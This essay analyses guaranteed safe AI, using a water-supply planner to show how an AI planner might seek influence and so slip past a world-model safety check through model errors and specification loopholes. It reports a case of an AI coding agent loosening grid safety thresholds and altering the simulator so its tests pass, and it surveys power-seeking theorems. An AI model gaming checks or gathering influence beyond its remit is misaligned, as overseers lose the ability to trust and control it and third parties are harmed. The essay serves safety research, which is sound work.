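# Instrumental incentives and loopholes in safety specifications: why plans that gain influence may evade a world-model check

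## What does a safety guarantee assume about errors in the world model?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for getting useful work out of powerful AI systems without trusting them. An AI system searches for a plan. A separate procedure then tries to prove, from a mathematical description of the world, that the plan stays within written limits on harm, and the system may act only if the proof succeeds. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues named the family and gave it a common definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024).

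Their case for proof begins with the limits of testing. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in probably fails less than once per million miles, but only under conditions like those of the test. If other motorists drive more aggressively once they are used to automated cars, the figure may no longer hold. A proof can do better because it covers every situation the underlying model describes, including ones nobody has tried. However, it does not cover situations where the model is wrong about the world. How much these errors matter depends on whether a capable AI system encounters them only occasionally, by chance, or much more often than chance would predict.

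### The four parts

Suppose a city asks an AI system to plan its clean water supply for the coming year. *A list of core AI safety problems* (Dalrymple, 2023) gives clean water as an example of the limited, constructive tasks that such a system might take on.

The *planner* is the AI system, or the part of it, that searches for plans and proposes one. A *plan* may be a fixed timetable for pumps, wells and repairs, or a policy, which is a rule that picks each action from the latest gauge readings. The planner ranks plans by a *score*, such as litres of clean water delivered minus the cost. The *world model* is a mathematical description that predicts what a plan would do to flows, pressures and the chemistry in the pipes. The *safety specification* states formally which predicted effects are acceptable, such as lead at the tap staying under the legal limit and no district going dry for more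 than six hours. The *verifier* uses the world model to try to prove that the plan meets the specification, or at least to put an upper limit on the probability that it does not. The plan then passes or fails, whatever its score. A score may also have no upper limit, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that a plan can satisfy completely.

Under their definition, a guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that meets three conditions:

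- The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by deliberating together.
- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
- The world model covers all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible it should be a sound overapproximation, a model that allows for everything the real system can do and possibly more.

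Formally, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what may follow. It can return a set because nobody can defend a single distribution on some matters, such as how residents will respond to a hosepipe ban. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

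The requirement that the model be complete is the hardest of the three conditions to audit. A council can debate a limit on lead, and a small, trusted program can check a proof line by line, but no comparable procedure certifies that a model has left nothing out.

Progress in AI increases this imbalance by making proofs easier to produce. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has run a programme on these lines, Safeguarded AI, since mid-2024. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that it had dropped its plan to fund specialised AI systems for the work because ordinary frontier models were likely to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The current plan, which Ammann set out in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, funds tools for modelling and verification, with water and wastewater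 operations among the possible uses. Ammann writes that as the search for proofs scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which the proofs take for granted.

### Two ways to pass the check and still do harm

Suppose the plan switches one district from river water to well water. The world model treats the two as interchangeable, but the well water is more corrosive. It strips the protective scale from old pipes and pushes lead above the limit. The specification forbids this outcome, but the verifier passes the plan because the model didn't predict the rise in lead. This is a *model error*, meaning that the world model's prediction about the plan is wrong in a way that matters for safety.

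Now suppose the plan involves buying pumping rights in the next valley and drawing down the aquifer there until the village wells fail. The model predicts this correctly, but the specification covers only lead, pressure and outages inside the city, so the plan passes again. This is a *specification loophole*, a harmful effect that the specification permits even if the world model predicts it correctly.

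The two faults need different repairs. Better data on pipe chemistry would have revealed the lead, but protecting the villages required somebody to think of adding another clause to the specification. The definition of guaranteed safe AI gives less protection here than it may seem to, because it requires the model to cover only effects relevant *to the specification*. If no clause covers village wells, the model may leave them out and still meet the condition.

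Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a simple stand-in for "harm" may match human judgement well in normal situations but reliably diverge from it once a system optimises against the stand-in. They infer that a specification may have to be highly accurate to hold up against a strong planner.

### A floor under the probability of safety

For model errors, though not for loopholes, Dalrymple and colleagues offer a very simple piece of arithmetic. Let a plan run for *n* steps, and let the world model be wrong with probability at most *e* at each step. If the verifier has proved the plan safe relative to the model, then the plan is safe in the real world with probability at least

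(1 − e)^n.

The proof applies as long as the model is right, so harm requires at least one model error. The chance of getting through any one step without an error is at least 1 − *e*, provided that the bound *e* holds regardless of what happened at earlier steps. Multiplying over *n* steps gives the formula, which is a lower bound on the chance of avoiding harm because an error makes harm possible but not certain.

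Suppose the water plan makes 100 decisions over the year and *e* is 0.001. The floor is then 0.999^100, or about 90%. If the plan made a decision every day, the floor would drop to 69%. To reach 99% over 100 decisions, the city would need a model ten times as reliable.

Now let 20 of the 100 steps take the system into unfamiliar conditions, for example hard pumping from a deep aquifer that the city has barely used, where the model is wrong 5% of the time. The other 80 steps stay at 0.001. The floor becomes

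0.999^80 × 0.95^20 ≈ 0.92 × 0.36 ≈ 0.33.

The floor has fallen from 90% to about 33%, and nearly all of the fall comes from a fifth of the steps. The proof is still valid relative to the model, but it would be wrong to keep quoting 90%. A single value of *e* for the whole plan would have to be 0.05, the highest rate at any step, and the floor would then be under 1%.

### Why an average is not enough

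The formula therefore applies only if *e* holds in the states that this particular plan visits. This is different from how often the model has been wrong in ordinary operation, which a water company can readily measure.

The two figures can differ widely without any sign of trouble in the records. Suppose heavy use of the deep aquifer makes up 1% of past operation, and the model errs on 5% of those steps but only about one in 2,000 of the rest. The average error rate over the whole record is then 0.001, the reassuring figure. On a plan that spends a fifth of its steps on heavy use of the aquifer, the model will err at an average rate of about 0.01, ten times as high. This is the same problem as the self-driving car's, but here it affects the value of *e*.

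Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general result of this kind. In their setting a program learns a model from data and then computes the policy that looks best according to the model. They bound how much worse that policy can do in reality than any rival policy:

extra cost ≤ planning error + ½ (c₁ + c₂) × H × average model error.

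Planning error is the amount by which the program fell short of the rival within the model, and *H* is a scale factor for costs and time horizon. The average model error is taken over the situations in the data. The mismatch factors can make the bound large even when this average is small. For the chosen policy, c₁ is the largest ratio between how often the policy enters a situation and how often the data include it; c₂ is the same ratio for the rival. In the aquifer example, c₁ would be about 20, since the plan spends 20% of its steps in conditions that fill 1% of the record. If a policy enters situations that the data never include, the factor has no upper limit, and a small average error then guarantees nothing. Ross and Bagnell also show that the bound is tight, meaning that in some cases the loss is as large as the formula allows.

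Their theorem is about cost rather than safety proofs, but the same accounting of errors applies to both. Their remedy is to run the policy the program has chosen, add what happens to the data, refit the model and repeat, which removes the dependence on c₁. This worked for aerobatics with a simulated helicopter. It is less suited to a city, which would have to try the plan on its residents to learn whether it was safe.

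Newer work on learned world models supports this. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), concludes that safety "cannot be inferred from predictive accuracy alone". It also observes that when a planner queries a model, the planner's search determines which parts of the model matter most. Prediction errors can also affect the safety check itself. According to *When World Models Lie* (2026), they can make a safety filter, a component that screens out unsafe actions, overconfident in precisely the regions that are unsafe.

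Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate these problems. They advise developers to assume that conditions will come to differ from those in the data, because powerful AI itself tends to create unprecedented situations. They want the model to represent its own uncertainty and the domain in which it applies. They also suggest approving plans only for limited periods and monitoring the system while it runs, with a trustworthy backup ready to take over when observations contradict the model.

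Monitoring works when the gauges show a discrepancy before the damage is done, which is plausible for falling pressure but much less so for salt water entering an aquifer. Monthly approval raises the guaranteed minimum probability of safety to about 99% for each month, but the minimum for the whole year is still about 90% unless the city uses the pauses to correct the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues give two broader replies to the complaint that the world is too complex to model. First, an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would itself show that sufficiently accurate prediction is possible. Second, every approach to safety rests on some beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Both points are fair, but the first shows only that a good enough model could exist. It doesn't show that the verifier's model is as good as the planner's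 own understanding of the situation.

### The argument in steps

So far we have only assumed that a plan includes the 20 bad steps. If plans ran into weak spots only as often as they appear in the historical record, the average would be a reasonable guide. The argument against relying on the guarantee is that a capable planner will tend to choose plans that include those steps.

1. Most objectives reward *influence*, the range of outcomes a planner can bring about, including through money, computing power, access and people. The reward is an *instrumental incentive*: influence helps with the goal without being the goal. (The thesis that very different goals create the same instrumental incentives goes by the name of *instrumental convergence*.) Spare cash and extra water rights are useful in a drought whatever the exact score.
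2. Plans that gain influence enter regions where the world model or the specification is weak. The city has decades of records on running its pumps and none on an AI system that dominates the regional water market.
3. The search for a high score favours those plans over ordinary ones that would also have passed the verifier.
4. So the planner no longer meets model errors and loopholes at random. It meets them far more often than plans from the *base distribution* would, that is, the spread of plans before any selection by score, such as those a competent human engineer might propose.

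The conclusion depends on the premises jointly. If a planner could gain influence in situations the world model predicts well, it might pursue influence all year without leaving the region where *e* is 0.001. If the search did not favour plans that gain influence, risky plans would be no more common in its results than among the engineer's proposals. A separate argument reaches the same conclusion without premise 1. Wang and colleagues note that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, and this could happen even if the planner had no use for influence.

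The best-known reply, from Dalrymple's 2023 list, targets premise 1 by giving the planner a *bounded objective*, which is one it can fully satisfy. The score has a maximum, a success probability of, say, 98% is enough, and nothing after a deadline earns credit. Such a planner should have little use for further influence, and so little reason to leave the conditions in which the model is reliable.

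## Does almost any objective gain from resources and influence?

This section starts with uncapped objectives because a cap on the score can only remove an incentive that an uncapped score would have created. The idea behind premise 1 is much older than guaranteed safe AI. In 2008, Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would, by default, have incentives to protect themselves, keep their current goals and acquire resources. The argument, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) recount it in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, does not assume ill will. Suppose a system always chooses the action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. If it predicts fewer paperclips after its own destruction, it has a reason to stay in working order, even though nobody gave it that goal. Omohundro's claim concerns highly capable, autonomous systems that choose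 actions by their predicted results.

Nick Bostrom's 2012 version, the instrumental convergence thesis, replaces "any design" with "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that this statement combines two claims. The first is that certain things, such as resources, would raise the chance of achieving most goals, and the second is that most intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. Thorstad uses a personal example to show how the inference can fail. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank for it, even with no risk of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about fairness and other people's welfare.

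A planner that searches by score is more likely than a person to pursue resources and influence when they are useful. It ranks plans by their scores, so fairness affects the ranking only if somebody has written it into the score. The safety specification rules out a plan only if one of its clauses applies. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that resources and influence are useful for almost any objective.

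### Taking resources from a region the score ignores

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a model to make Omohundro's reasoning precise. They divide the universe into regions. At each step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each, and the resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there. An action may use up resources or produce more. At the end, each region contributes utility that depends only on its own final state, and the agent follows whichever feasible strategy yields the highest total.

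In the water example, the city is one region and the next valley is another. If the score counts only what happens in the city, the state of the valley makes no difference to it, and the valley is useful only as a source of supplies. The question is when the best plan will take them. The answer turns on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a *cheap lunch*, a course of action in one region that gives back everything put into it and at some point yields something extra. They have in mind investments that pay for themselves, such as solar panels. They prove three results:

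1. Suppose the total doesn't depend on a region, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that some best strategy leaves idle. Then at least one best strategy extracts resources from the region.
2. Suppose also that the extracted resources make possible a better result elsewhere than any strategy could reach without them. Then every best strategy extracts resources from the region.
3. This remains true if the total does depend on the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the largest difference the region's own state can make.

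The third result is the most useful here, because a careful city would give the valley some weight. Suppose the score includes a penalty for damage there, worth at most 2 million litres of delivered water, and the valley's water would deliver another 5 million litres to the city. If the pumping yields at least the resources it uses, every top-scoring plan draws on the valley. Only a penalty at least as large as the gain could change that.

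A toy world shows how thoroughly an agent can extract resources. Each region is a row of bits. Burning a bit destroys it and yields one unit of energy, which can turn a 0 into a 1. The agent's utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region. If a region has zero weight and other regions have enough 0s to use the energy, every best strategy burns all of that region's bits, or all but one. If the region has positive weight, the agent still interferes with it, burning bits or turning them into 1s until at most one 0 is left.

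The theorems are not mathematically difficult, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares say, and their conclusions depend mostly on the assumptions. In the model, extra resources never hurt, whereas real water rights bring maintenance bills and lawsuits. The model also assumes that regions affect one another only through the agent's stock of resources, and that the agent always finds the best strategy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that their results may reveal little about what a particular limited algorithm will find.

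Thorstad (2024) adds in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that human designers choose the weights. They could give a very large weight to the region where people live, and the same theorems would then predict that resources flow into it. This is a fair point about humanity as a whole, which no designer is likely to forget, but it is less reassuring about the village wells, because designers can only give weight to regions they have thought of.

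### Counting the places where the best outcome could be

A second line of work counts options instead of resources. Suppose the city must choose between two contracts in January. The single-source contract commits it to the river for the whole year. The three-source contract excludes the river but lets the planner choose any one of three wells. Each of the four sources would lead to some final score. An outsider who doesn't know the scoring rule might treat the four scores as independent draws from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero. Each source is then equally likely to score highest, so the three-source contract includes the best source with probability three in four.

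Counting gives the same answer without probabilities. There are 24 ways to assign four different scores, say 10, 7, 4 and 1, to the four sources. The river gets the 10 in 6 of them, and one of the wells gets it in the other 18.

The planner in this example has no built-in preference for flexibility. It has the scoring rule and could pick its source in January. It chooses the three-source contract more often only because that contract allows more outcomes, so the best outcome is more likely to be among them.

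The figure of three in four also depends on the three-source contract costing nothing and on the wells' scores being independent. If the scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the contract costs 0.1, its chance of coming out ahead falls to 65%. At a cost of 0.25, the two contracts are about equally likely to come out ahead. If the three wells always produced the same score, they would count as one option, and the odds would be equal even if the contract cost nothing.

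Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved general results of this kind. Their setting is the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states, each action fixes the probabilities of the next state, and each state carries a reward. They define the power of a state *s* as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

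Here V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can obtain from *s* onwards, and R(s) is the reward for *s* itself, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The average is taken over a distribution of reward functions, so a state has high POWER if it is a good starting point for many different goals. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a POWER of 1/2. A state from which the agent can move to any one of three others and stay there has a POWER of 3/4, the expected value of the largest of three draws.

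The main result about options compares two actions, *a* and *b*, and relies on a symmetry between the futures they leave open. Swapping the labels of some pairs of states must turn every future available after *b* into one available after *a*, and the agent must have no other way to reach the states involved. Under these conditions, if any reward function's rewards are rearranged among the states in every possible way, at least as many rearrangements favour *a* as favour *b*. "Tend to" in the paper's title means only this. The result can be a bare majority or even a tie, though it can't be a tie for every reward function if *a* adds an option that is sometimes strictly the best.

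For agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, a similar comparison applies to the long-run patterns they can settle into. Such models usually represent shutdown as a state with no exit, which is a single pattern, while staying on leaves many others available. In Pac-Man, for example, running into the nearest ghost leads to one "game over" screen, and avoiding it leaves thousands of possible endings. Avoiding the ghost is therefore best under most rearrangements of the rewards.

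The result about options depends on symmetries that Turner and colleagues describe as hard to satisfy, and real networks of pipes and contracts rarely contain exact copies of one another. They call the step from options to hoarding resources a conjecture. They also show that gaining extra power can waste time. In one small environment, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with 2/3, yet north-east is the best first move for two-thirds of rewards. Similarly, a planner that already knows it will use the river gains nothing by first securing a position that would also let it use the wells.

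All these results concern optimal policies, which no real planner is guaranteed to find. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) remove that restriction in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They consider any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and returns the probability of choosing each outcome. The procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if changing the parameter can redirect its choices from the first set to the second.

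Their illustration is a simplified Pac-Man with three endings: meeting the ghost, a cherry or an apple. If these have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, a maximiser runs into the ghost. Swapping the 10 with the 5 sends it to the cherry, and swapping the 10 with the 0 sends it to the apple. Every utility function that favours the ghost therefore has two variants that favour survival. More generally, if *n* such swaps always redirect the choice and never produce the same variant twice, at least *n* times as many variants favour the larger set of outcomes as favour the smaller one. For the two water contracts, *n* is 3, which matches the ratio of 18 to 6.

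The condition covers a procedure that chooses at random, but it excludes one that picks the ghost whatever its parameter is. It would also exclude a planner that reprinted last year's pump timetable regardless of the score. A city would be unlikely to verify such a planner, because it wants to be able to change the score and get a different plan.

However, the theorem also requires that the procedure might actually receive every swapped parameter. If the city would only use a few carefully written scores, rearranged versions of those scores may not be among the ones it would use, and in that case the count does not apply.

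### What goals drawn at random can show

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random, and still reaches a much weaker conclusion than Bostrom's. Rational agents with random desires are biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping their present desires. Thorstad's 2024 paper, which summarises these results, also lists a bias towards preserving options, but not one towards acquiring resources. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the bias towards keeping one's desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require it, but the water example doesn't depend on that bias.

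A bias of this kind shifts the odds, for example from one in two to three in four. That is a poor basis for predicting catastrophe, but it may be enough for premise 1, which requires only that influence be useful more often than not. A water planner can leave less to chance by holding reserves, locking in contracts and limiting what other users can pump, all of which extend its influence.

Thorstad's 2026 paper challenges the counting argument. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, and where it only counts sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most rearrangements of the rewards favour going there. Either AI safety has a remarkably easy solution, or a sophisticated agent would regard all the states in Dreamland as much the same and value them alike. The second answer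 is far more believable, but it undermines the original argument about shutdown, which also counted states as if each had its own independent value. The count of water contracts had the same problem when the three wells shared one score.

Thorstad also objects that the rearrangements have little to do with how an agent got its goals. A person's upbringing can make them unlikely to prefer robbing an old lady to helping her across the street, however many other crimes one adds to the list. Training and design could likewise make harmful preferences unlikely in an AI system. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but say it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

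Premise 1 is best defended without relying on random goals. Money and pumping rights are useful because of what they allow a planner to do, however finely anyone divides up the outcomes, and the model of regions and resources involves no counting. Guaranteed safe AI also has an advantage over the general debate because the score is written down, so the city can check whether the best attainable score would rise if the planner had 10% more money or water rights. In mathematical optimisation, the rate of improvement per extra unit of a resource is called its *shadow price*, and it is zero when the planner already has more than it can use. An engineer can therefore test premise 1 for a given score by calculation. However, the calculation is only as good as the world model, and a resource that the model leaves out will have no shadow price.

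The objectives people write probably also reward resources more often than random objectives would, though this is a guess about practice rather than a proven result. A random objective is as likely to favor an untouched aquifer as a full reservoir, but cities, companies and ministries mostly want output, and producing it takes resources.

### Different kinds of power

Even a planner that benefits from influence may have to give up one kind to get another. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) studies agents that choose between branches of a decision tree. Each branch offers a set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes), and a position is more powerful if it offers a wider set. The agents maximise expected utility, and their goals are drawn at random under deliberately weak assumptions: no outcome is favoured in advance, no pattern of preferences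 is ruled out, and complete indifference almost never occurs.

If one branch offers every lottery that another does and some more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose the branch with more lotteries. If that branch extends the other's range in every direction, as a larger supply of some all-purpose resource might, the agent will almost certainly choose it.

Gallow warns that some definitions of power make its usefulness a tautology. Tarsney replies that the results still matter because they imply that an agent may give something up or take a risk to reach the more powerful position.

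Most real choices add some options and remove others. Tarsney proves that, for such choices, no measure of power can both rank every pair of branches and correctly predict which of the two a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A branch called Shield lets the agent rule out any one of them and makes the other three equally likely. A branch called Lever lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome has an expected utility of 1 from Shield and 5/6 from Lever. If it cares about getting only one of the four, it can expect 1/3 from Shield and 1/2 from Lever. Which branch offers more power therefore depends on the agent's goal.

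Tarsney makes an exception for near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would benefit from such power, unless gaining it required a very large sacrifice or the agent's prospects were already excellent. But Tarsney expects the thesis to predict little about AI agents in a world like today's, with many powerful actors and heavy penalties for overreach.

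A city's water planner works in such a world, but its score is known, so the city can compare emergency storage (a Shield) with bargaining power over suppliers (a Lever) by calculating how much each adds to the score. A planner doesn't need absolute power over everything to be in Tarsney's exceptional case. Control of the regional water market would give it nearly absolute power over water, which may be all its score depends on.

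### How much is more?

Bostrom argued, for example, that a superintelligent agent with the goal of calculating the decimals of pi would in many situations have reason to acquire an unlimited amount of physical resources. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means to say that acquiring resources "promotes" a goal. The natural answer is that it raises the probability of success, but this requires a baseline for comparison, and the obvious candidates fail.

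Suppose an applicant is certain to get a job by writing to either the head of department or the dean, and will write to the dean if not to the head. Writing to the head doesn't make success any more likely, but it still guarantees the job, so it surely promotes the goal. Sharadin resolves this by treating promotion as a comparison between two specific actions. Writing to the head promotes getting the job when compared with writing to the college president, who would turn the applicant down, but not when compared with writing to the dean.

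On this account, whether Bostrom's argument works depends on the alternative to acquiring extreme resources. If the alternative is having none, acquiring them does promote almost any goal, but this is harmless because agents will rarely face that choice. It would be alarming if extreme resources also promoted almost any goal better than moderate ones, but for a great many goals they don't. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum can buy it as reliably with a dollar as with a million.

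A planner that searches by score makes these comparisons because it ranks moderate plans alongside extravagant ones. Which plan ranks higher depends on how the score is defined. If the score is litres delivered minus cost and the city can sell any surplus, large water rights may well beat moderate ones, and the stick of gum is a poor guide. If a moderate plan already earns the maximum score, the extra rights add nothing and Sharadin is correct. The reply from bounded objectives works only if designers can write scores of this second type.

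Sharadin also suspects that any such reasons to acquire resources are very weak. But when plans are ranked by score, even a slight advantage moves a plan up unless something else in the score outweighs it.

### How strong the premise has to be

Much of this dispute is about a far stronger claim than premise 1. Thorstad's 2026 paper states it as the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. None of the theorems comes close to proving this. Turner and colleagues prove results about options and shutdown, but an agent can keep its options open in order to save the whales. Thorstad also cites Gallow's argument that disempowering people might close options off by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states, which seek power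 without necessarily destroying their rivals, perhaps because they give modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

The best reply is that there is good reason for caution even without proof that AI systems will seek power. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, but adds that nothing in the paper shows the goals of actual AI systems to be anything like random. Turner and colleagues likewise say that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

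The argument about loopholes needs only a weak form of the premise, that plans with high scores tend to have wider effects than the plans a competent engineer would propose. Suppose 5% of engineers' plans acquire water from outside the city, and 40% of the planner's top-scoring plans do. The weak form then holds for this score, even if no plan resists shutdown or threatens a government. Such plans could still do serious harm by draining the village wells.

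The objection about catastrophe does not count against this weaker claim, and the biases Gallow identifies partly support it. Because kinds of power are hard to rank, it is harder to foresee which wide effects a plan will have, but this is no reason to expect narrow effects. Sharadin's point still holds for any score that a plan can satisfy with moderate resources.

The most serious remaining doubt is about random goals. The three-in-four figure describes scores drawn at random, so it provides no estimate for the one score that a particular city has written. That score could even favor plans that hold fewer resources. Engineers like safety margins, but a planner whose score subtracts costs may do best by cutting them, storing less water and running pumps closer to their limits. Such a plan could outscore every engineer's proposal without gaining more influence than they do. The weak form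 of the premise would then be false for that score. The plan might still run into model errors, but not because it pursued influence.

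## Why would plans that gain influence fall where models and specifications are weakest?

High-scoring plans may have wider effects than an engineer's plans. Those effects undermine the verifier only if the world model predicts them badly or the specification fails to cover them. Premise 2 makes that connection, and it is the least studied step of the argument. A plan's *reach* is the extent of its effects beyond the city's own network. There are four separate reasons to expect these problems to grow with reach, two concerning model errors and two concerning loopholes.

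### Few records of large interventions

A world model learned from data is most reliable for the kinds of activity that produced the data. Suppose the city has only pumped between 1 and 3 million litres a day from its deep aquifer. One model predicts that the water level falls by 2 metres for every million litres a day. A second model predicts a fall of 1.8Q + 0.1Q² metres, where Q is the pumping rate in millions of litres a day. Within the recorded range, their predictions differ by at most 30 centimetres, which ordinary scatter in the readings could hide. At 20 million litres a day, the first model predicts a fall of 40 metres and the second predicts 76.

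*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives the general reason, which is that many predictors fit a finite sample but far fewer are right outside it. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many machine-learning methods tend to make confident but wrong predictions in novel situations. An engineer would rarely propose pumping at nearly seven times the record rate, but a plan to supply the whole region might depend on it.

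### Influence changes what the model treats as fixed

More pumping records would settle which aquifer model is right. More records would help less with prices, laws and habits, because the plan itself can change them. Suppose the world model contains a price for water rights, estimated in years when the city bought 2% of the rights on sale. That price is accurate for a small buyer, but if the planner sets out to buy 40%, the price will rise, farmers may rush to drill new wells, and the regional parliament may rewrite the law.

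Machine-learning researchers call this kind of feedback *performativity*. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes it with a function that maps a deployed model's parameters to the data that appear after people respond to the model. *Performative Power* (2022) measures how far a firm can steer people. A firm with little of this power can do no better than fit a model to the data it observes, but a monopoly can have enough power to change the data. Competition reduces this power, and two firms that offer perfect substitutes may have none. Similarly, a dominant buyer of water can't treat the price as given the way a small buyer can.

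This mechanism depends on influence more directly than the shortage of data does. A clumsy local plan can also run the pumps in unfamiliar conditions, but only a plan with some influence over farmers and legislators can change what they do.

### Harms that nobody wrote down

Even with a perfect world model, the specification would still have gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares them to the gaps in commercial contracts, which are routinely incomplete because drafting takes effort and some terms cannot be enforced. It concludes that designers should expect the objective they specify to keep differing from what people want, and should plan for it.

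The gaps are unlikely to be spread evenly. People who write a specification for water plans will think of the harms that earlier plans caused, such as lead contamination and outages. If no earlier plan dried up the village wells, nobody had a reason to write a clause about wells.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe a similar case at an electricity company. A coding agent maintains the grid's software and is scored on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The grid now risks a catastrophic blackout. Designers could forbid either move once they had thought of it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many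 possible failures to list in advance.

They also prove a lower bound on the information that a safe objective must contain:

bits ≥ D / p.

Here p is a capable agent's best chance of bringing about any single outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is larger when pursuing an arbitrary goal leaves the world further below the lowest acceptable value. If the lowest acceptable value is 0.5 and arbitrary goals lead to about 0.01, D is roughly 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, designers would then have to supply at least 2.3 million bits.

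The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one dry well is bad gives no information about the next. Real clauses, however, cover many outcomes at once. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to clusters of equally good outcomes and argue that p could remain just as small. But p could be close to 1. For example, the outcomes in which the network runs much as it did last year form a cluster of roughly equally acceptable outcomes that a planner can nearly always reach, and for such a cluster the bound is only a few bits. The result is more worrying for open-ended objectives, where nobody can describe a good outcome in advance.

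### What happens to the things an objective omits

A gap does no damage unless there is an incentive to choose a plan that uses it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how this incentive arises when the things people value compete for the same resources.

In their model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world. A constraint limits the attributes jointly, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. An AI system receives an objective that includes only some of the attributes and increases that objective step by step as far as it can. If the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the system could score higher by lowering that attribute a little further and raising one that the objective includes.

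Take four attributes: the amount of water delivered in the city, its purity, the health of the river and the level of the village wells. Let total value be their sum, and let none of them fall below 0. For the constraint, borrow one that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use in an example about content recommendation: the squares of the attributes may add up to at most 100. The best possible state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Now suppose the score counts only the two city attributes. The outcome depends on whether the specification sets minimum levels, or floors, for the other two:

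| Floors in the specification | Each city attribute | River | Wells | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| River at least 4 | 6.5 | 4 | 0 | 17.0 |
| River and wells at least 4 | 5.8 | 4 | 4 | 19.7 |

With both floors, the result is nearly as good as the ideal, even though the score is still badly incomplete. If only the river has a floor, the wells still end at 0.

A second theorem gives conditions under which the damage has no limit. For any level of total value, however low, optimisation eventually pushes total value down to that level or below if two conditions hold. First, the possible states at or above the level must form a closed and bounded set, which means roughly that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or takes the world below the level. Second, the lowest possible value of some omitted attribute must be low enough. One review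 of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, gave the deflating summary that an optimal agent can do arbitrarily badly if some part of the space is arbitrarily bad.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that people may avoid harm because attributes can't fall below their minimum values. If all four attributes start at 3, a planner that ignores the river and the wells raises total value from 12 to 14.1. If they start at 4.5, the same planner lowers it from 18 to 14.1. Neth also objects that the theorem excludes any measure of value with a limit on how bad things can get, and proposes a simpler condition. Some omitted attribute must be above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum must be worse than today. Under this condition, a planner that optimises the incomplete objective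 for long enough will leave people worse off than they started. Starting at 4.5 meets the condition, because with the wells at 0 the total can't exceed 17.3, which is below the initial 18.

Influence does not appear in these theorems, which assume that the planner can draw on every attribute. A real planner can take only from what it can reach. A planner that controls only the city's pumps can hardly affect the village wells, but one that owns the valley's pumping rights can empty them. The specification has the same gap in both cases, but only the planner with more influence can use it.

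### The nearest unblocked strategy

Once the city discovers such a plan, it can add a clause against buying pumping rights in the next valley. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, explains why this may achieve little. If a search ranked the forbidden plan highly because of its results, the plan it selects next is likely to be the most similar one that the rules allow. In the article's example, an AI system has the goal of making people happy. Its programmers forbid it to give people heroin, so it considers cocaine. After they forbid it to administer any drugs, it plans to pay humans to do so.

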